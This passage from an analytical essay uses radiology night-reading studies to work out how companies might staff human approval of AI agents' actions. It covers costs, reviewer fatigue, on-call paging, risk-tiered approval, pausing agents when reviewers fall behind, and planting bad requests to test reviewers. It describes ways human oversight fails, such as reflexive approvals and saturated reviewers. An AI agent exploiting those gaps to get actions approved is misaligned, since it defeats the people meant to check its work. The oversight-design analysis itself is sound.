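The second reading is partly a legal requirement. Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, does not pay for care performed abroad, so overseas radiologists provide only preliminary reports. Kalyanpur and Mathur object that this duplicates work (*Offshore reporting of radiologic examinations supplementing healthcare delivery worthy of Medicare reimbursement*, 2023), although Kalyanpur belongs to a company that sells overseas readings. A company with approvers abroad would have to decide for itself whether to trust their decisions or pay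 somebody to check them.

Hospitals can also share radiologists. One American company that Brice describes expected to read about 180,000 night scans in 2003 for about 200 hospitals, or about 900 per hospital. At the usual price of $50 to $80 per scan, a hospital would have paid $45,000 to $72,000 for the year, while the average salary offered to a radiologist was $317,000. Small companies with only two or three agent requests a night might benefit from a similar service if they were willing to show their code to outsiders.

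Moving existing staff to a better time zone can be difficult. Massachusetts General Hospital planned to staff a late-night service in Bangalore with its own radiologists, but nobody in Boston would move there, even on the same salary.

### Faster reports, similar hospital stays

Vancouver General Hospital put senior radiologists on site at all hours, and researchers compared about 6,000 head scans from before and after the change. The mean time to a first interpretation fell from 9 hours 38 minutes to 54 minutes, according to AuntMinnie's *24/7 availability of radiologists speeds up emergency CT*. The final report took 2 hours instead of 26. But the most urgent patients' average stay in the emergency department fell by only 25 minutes, from 3 hours 52 minutes to 3 hours 27.

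The stay was already much shorter than the wait for a reading. Although the two figures cover different groups of patients, they suggest that doctors often went ahead without the radiologist. The two periods were also a year apart, so other changes at the hospital may have contributed.

Mount Sinai Hospital in Toronto tried a cheaper approach. Until August 2011, its senior radiologists issued final reports on CT scans (detailed cross-sectional X-rays) only from 8:00 to 17:00. After that, the senior on call also read the evening's scans by 22:00 and the night's by 8:00. *Clinical impact of extending after-hours radiology coverage for emergency department computed tomography* (Dabbo, Varner and colleagues, 2014) compared the 12 weeks before the change with the 12 weeks after. The time from scan to dictated report fell from 10.4 hours to 2.8, and the time to final report fell from 29.7 hours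 to 9.4. The hospital paid little extra, because the radiologists would have read the same scans anyway.

Patients' stays did not get shorter in Toronto either. Dabbo and colleagues infer that emergency doctors use whichever report arrives first, preliminary or final. Many of these hospital approval steps therefore delayed the final report more than they delayed treatment.

An agent that has to stop for approval loses all the time it spends waiting, so faster answers should help it more than they helped these patients. A company could also copy the emergency doctors by having a junior employee or a second AI model give provisional approval at night. The agent would continue, and a senior person would confirm or reverse the decision in the morning. This would suit a change to a test version of a website, but not a payment.

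### Errors at a distance and at night

Most accuracy studies count discrepancies between the first report and a senior radiologist's later one. Wong, Roubal and colleagues (2005) examined 124,870 outsourced readings and put the accuracy at 98.9%, or about one discrepancy in 90 readings.

*Daytime, evening, and overnight* (Zhou, Hanna and colleagues, 2023) reports major discrepancies in only 0.14% of 5.9 million scans read for an American company. That rate is probably too low. Radiologists at the client hospitals reported disagreements voluntarily, according to Applied Radiology's *Discrepancies Found Among 5.9 Million Radiological Examinations*, and busy radiologists will have left some unreported.

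*The Accuracy of On-Call CT Reporting in Teleradiology Networks* (Storjohann, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) covers 7,209 scans that the same 20 radiologists at a German hospital read outside normal hours, some from their own hospital and some from eight smaller ones. Senior colleagues checked every report and made clinically important changes to 5.8% of the remote reports and 6.1% of the in-house ones, although the radiologists could not see earlier scans for the remote cases. Reading scans remotely therefore did no measurable harm. The study does not show whether reading during the day helps, because the radiologists read the remote scans in Germany too, on the same nights and weekends.

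The best evidence on fatigue comes from Patel, Pizzitola and colleagues (2020), in *Radiologists Make More Errors Interpreting Off-Hours Body CT Studies during Overnight Assignments*. They compared the day and night assignments of 32 radiology fellows, who had finished their general training and were specialising. Attending physicians reviewed all 10,090 scans within ten hours and counted the mistakes that affected care. The fellows made such mistakes in 2.0% of daytime scans and 3.0% of night-time scans. The night-time rate rose from 2.5% in the first half of the night to 3.7% in the second.

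Patient Safety Solutions' *The Off-Hours Effect in Radiology* (2020) reports that every fellow had at least 11 hours off before an assignment and that the work was less intense at night. So rest beforehand and a quieter shift do not remove the problem with reading scans at night.

But night work does not always lead to more errors. In *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists*, seniors corrected slightly, but not significantly, fewer reports from the night than from the day. That hospital gave its juniors 24 hours of rest before a night shift and 48 afterwards. Dean, Qadi and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call*, checked 993 overnight reports by trainees in Nottingham and found no significant link between the hour and the discrepancy rate. With so few scans, they could easily have missed an effect as small as the one Patel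 and colleagues found.

The difficulty of a scan may matter more than the hour it is read. In Zhou and colleagues' data, major discrepancies in common scans were almost as rare overnight (0.14%) as by day (0.13%), but for advanced scans the rate rose from 0.15% by day to 0.23% overnight. They suggest keeping advanced scans for the daytime where possible.

If fatigue affects people who approve agents' actions in the same proportion as it affected Patel's fellows, a reviewer who misses 10% of bad requests by day would miss about 15% at night. That reviewer would still catch about 85% of them, so fatigue is a poor reason to have no reviewer at night.

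### What one seat costs

Keeping one reviewer always on duty takes 4.2 full-time people, before allowing for leave or sickness. If each person is actually at work for 1,800 hours a year, it takes 4.9. At an illustrative $150,000 per person, including benefits, this coverage costs $630,000 a year before allowing for leave and sickness, and $730,000 after.

Hospitals often need even more people, because night staff want time to recover. *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* (Aquino, Shah and Kaplan, 2025) reports that dedicated night teams most commonly work seven nights and then take 14 days off. With ten-hour shifts, this schedule uses three radiologists to cover 70 hours a week, when fewer than two could cover those hours by working 40 each. If a company staffed its nights this way and the other 98 hours normally, it would need about 5.5 people for the seat, at a cost of roughly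 $820,000.

A more demanding schedule may cost less at first but lead more radiologists to leave. Night radiologists who alternated one week on with one week off were less likely to expect to stay for more than five years. Some said in the survey that a week was not enough time to recover. Of those who had left night jobs, 67% had done so within three years.

How much the agents gain depends on how quickly the reviewer answers. An agent that needs approval after every hour of work runs 45 hours a week if reviewers answer instantly but only from 9 to 5 on weekdays. It runs 155 hours if a reviewer is always on duty and answers in five minutes, but only 88 if each answer takes 54 minutes, which was the average for a head scan in Vancouver even after the change.

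If each answer takes five minutes, the agent gains 110 hours a week. Covering the 128 hours outside the working week takes 3.2 extra people and costs about $9,200 a week, or $84 for each hour the agent gains. With five such agents, the cost falls to $17 an hour, still far above the $2.50 an hour for a powerful chip in the earlier training example. Night staffing therefore makes most sense for a company with many agents, or one whose work is worth much more than the computing it uses.

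Offices in three time zones would let everyone work by day, but they would not reduce the number of people needed, and somebody would still have to work at weekends.

### Brief checks on evenings and weekends

A reviewer who looks in briefly can remove much of the waiting for a tiny fraction of the cost. If someone clears the queue at 9:00 on Saturday and again at 9:00 on Sunday, the 64-hour weekend splits into gaps of 16, 24 and 24 hours. By the formula used earlier for requests that arrive at random moments,

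mean wait = (4 × 16²/2 + 16²/2 + 24²/2 + 24²/2) / 168 = 1,216 / 168 ≈ 7.2 hours

Without the two checks, it is 15.2 hours. The table assumes each check takes half an hour and reviewers earn their ordinary pay of $150,000 for a year of 40-hour weeks.

| Cover outside 9 to 5 on weekdays | Extra hours per week | Extra cost per year | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 15.2 hours |
| Sunday at 9:00 | 0.5 | $1,900 | 9.5 hours |
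| Saturday and Sunday at 9:00 | 1 | $3,800 | 7.2 hours |
| The same, plus 22:00 every evening | 4.5 | $17,000 | 3.9 hours |
| Reviewer always on duty | 128 | $480,000 | Minutes |

Few people would give up part of every weekend for an hour's ordinary pay, but even at five times that rate, the two morning checks would cost less than $20,000 a year.

For an agent on one continuous job, the benefit depends on how long it can run after each approval. If it needs approval every 24 running hours, the weekend checks raise its running time from 120 hours a week to 168, the same as an agent that needs no approval. If it needs approval every 16 running hours, the total rises from 80 hours to 112. An agent that needs approval every running hour gains only two hours, because it stops again an hour after each weekend check.

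Half an hour is enough to answer questions and approve next steps, but not to review a weekend's output properly. The agent in the earlier example makes 32 changes over a weekend, which would take about 26 hours to review at 0.8 hours each. The weekend reviewer should therefore deal with whatever is stopping an agent and leave finished work until Monday.

### On-call approval and risky actions

A company could also let the agent page someone at home. The wait may be only a few minutes, and the company doesn't have to pay for a whole night of work. But the person has to make a decision right after waking up. Savvas Nicolaou, the principal investigator in Vancouver, compared waking a radiologist at 2 a.m. to read thousands of images with waking a pilot and expecting them to be alert at once.

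A night call can also keep the reviewer from working the next day. Radiologists who took night calls typically had a half or full day off to recover, according to Brice. With the same time off, a reviewer who checks ten changes a day would miss five or ten of them. If the call restarts one agent at 1:00, the agent gains eight hours before the office opens, enough for four changes. So waking someone for a single routine agent probably loses more work than it gains. Calling makes more sense when one answer restarts several agents, or when something is going wrong.

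Companies can call people less often by sending them only risky actions. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft, proposes levels of autonomy for agents in finance. At one level, a loan agent pauses before each change to the bank's systems. At the next, an agent that monitors trades closes low-scoring alerts itself and refers any that involve a restricted security or an unknown pattern. At the highest, a card-fraud system decides within milliseconds, software blocks anything outside its limits, and a person hears about it afterwards.

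This works less well at night as the number of agents grows. Suppose an agent makes one decision an hour that would ordinarily need approval, and one in 20 of those is risky enough for a call. A single agent would wake someone on about 56% of weeknights, and five agents would average four calls a night. Five agents would average fewer than one call a night only if no more than about one decision in 100 needed a person.

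Risk-based approval leaves people with the hardest decisions, but hard scans are where radiologists' accuracy fell most overnight. A company might do better to hold risky actions until morning, unless the delay is dangerous, and let the agent do other work meanwhile. The agent could have wide permissions during the day, when it can ask for approval, and narrower ones, enforced by software, at night.

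### Pausing agents when reviewers fall behind

Reviewers can have too much work even when someone is always on duty. *Workload for radiologists during on-call hours* reports that on-call work, weighted for difficulty, grew fourfold between 2006 and 2020. One possible failure of systems with several agents, according to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), is that oversight saturates faster than people can intervene.

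A company can pause its agents when reviewers can't keep up, whereas a hospital can't stop patients from arriving. Suppose a night reviewer can check 1.25 changes an hour and three agents together produce 1.5. Over a 16-hour night, the agents produce 24 changes and the reviewer can check 20. Pausing the least important agent for half the night cuts their output to 20. The company loses no accepted work that night, since nobody would have checked the other four changes, and the more important requests wait less.

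The pause should start automatically, for example when more than three requests are waiting. A tired reviewer who has to decide when to pause an agent may find it easier to approve requests faster instead.

### Fast approvals and planted errors

A quick approval may mean that the request was simple or that the reviewer barely read it. Users approve nearly all of Claude Code's permission prompts, but the approval rate alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right. Hsu and colleagues would count a log of reflexive approvals as evidence that an agent does not really operate under human approval, even if it is documented as doing so.

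Speed is an unreliable measure of attention. Aquino and colleagues describe an experiment by Hanna and colleagues in which radiologists looked at 20 bone X-rays, 15 of them with fractures, once after a day shift and once after a night shift. After the night shift, they took 45% longer per case but did worse. A company that set a minimum reading time could therefore slow approvals without improving them.

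The experiment worked because the researchers already knew which bones had fractures. A company can test its reviewers the same way by planting bad requests, such as one to delete the wrong folder, among the real ones and counting how many the reviewers reject. The system must block the planted action even if somebody approves it. The planted requests should be rare and realistic, or reviewers will learn to spot them.

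A few planted errors are enough to reveal a reviewer who approves everything, because one who normally catches 90% of errors would miss two out of two only once in 100 tries. Measuring fatigue takes far more. A company would need about 200 planted errors on each shift to have a good chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 90% by day to 80% at night. It would probably have to combine the results of several reviewers over many months.

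### Errors that nobody sees until morning

Hospitals that leave the final reading of night scans until the next day sometimes have to call patients back. *Overnight attending radiologist coverage decreases imaging-related emergency department recalls* (2021) compared two years of next-day final readings at one hospital with a year in which senior radiologists issued final reports overnight. Scan-related recalls fell from 54 and 61 in the two earlier years to seven, while the number of patients with overnight scans rose slightly, to 9,992. At the earlier rate, the hospital would have had about 61 recalls, so it avoided roughly 54, or one for every 280 scans.

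Whether that justifies a night shift depends on how much harm a late correction does. *Overnight resident versus 24-hour attending radiologist coverage*, a review of earlier studies, argues that trainees make so few errors that senior cover may not meaningfully improve accuracy. In Nottingham, 5.6% of the trainees' reports contained a discrepancy that could have changed treatment. Yet Dean and colleagues found no documented harm to those patients two years later, which they credit to the check the next morning.

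A morning check helps only if somebody acts on it. Patient Safety Solutions points out that both the patient and the emergency doctor may have gone home by the time the second reading arrives. Adam Schaffer of the malpractice insurer CRICO warns in its *Teleradiology Risks Elevated* that a finding may get no response if nobody knows to look out for the second report. An agent's morning report needs a named reader with the authority to reverse what the agent did.

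An unattended agent that makes a mistake just after 17:00 can build on it for 16 hours on a weeknight, or 64 over a weekend. Compared with a gated agent, which would have stood idle, it wastes only computing if its work is easy to discard. Suppose it has a one-in-ten chance of going wrong in any 16 hours, and everything it does from then until the next check is worthless. With a constant error rate of λ per hour, the expected useful time in a run of *T* hours is

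(1 − *e*^(−λ*T*)) / λ

where λ is about 0.0066. The agent gets 15.2 useful hours out of a 16-hour night, but only 52 out of a 64-hour weekend. If someone checks at 9:00 on Saturday and Sunday and puts it back on course, it gets nearly 60. The brief weekend visits that help gated agents can therefore also help unattended ones.

The formula gives bad hours a value of zero, but they can do harm. An agent that sends wrong payments or deletes customers' records all night loses more than it could have gained by working correctly, and a morning check may come too late to undo the damage. An unsupervised agent should not have permission to send payments or delete customers' records.
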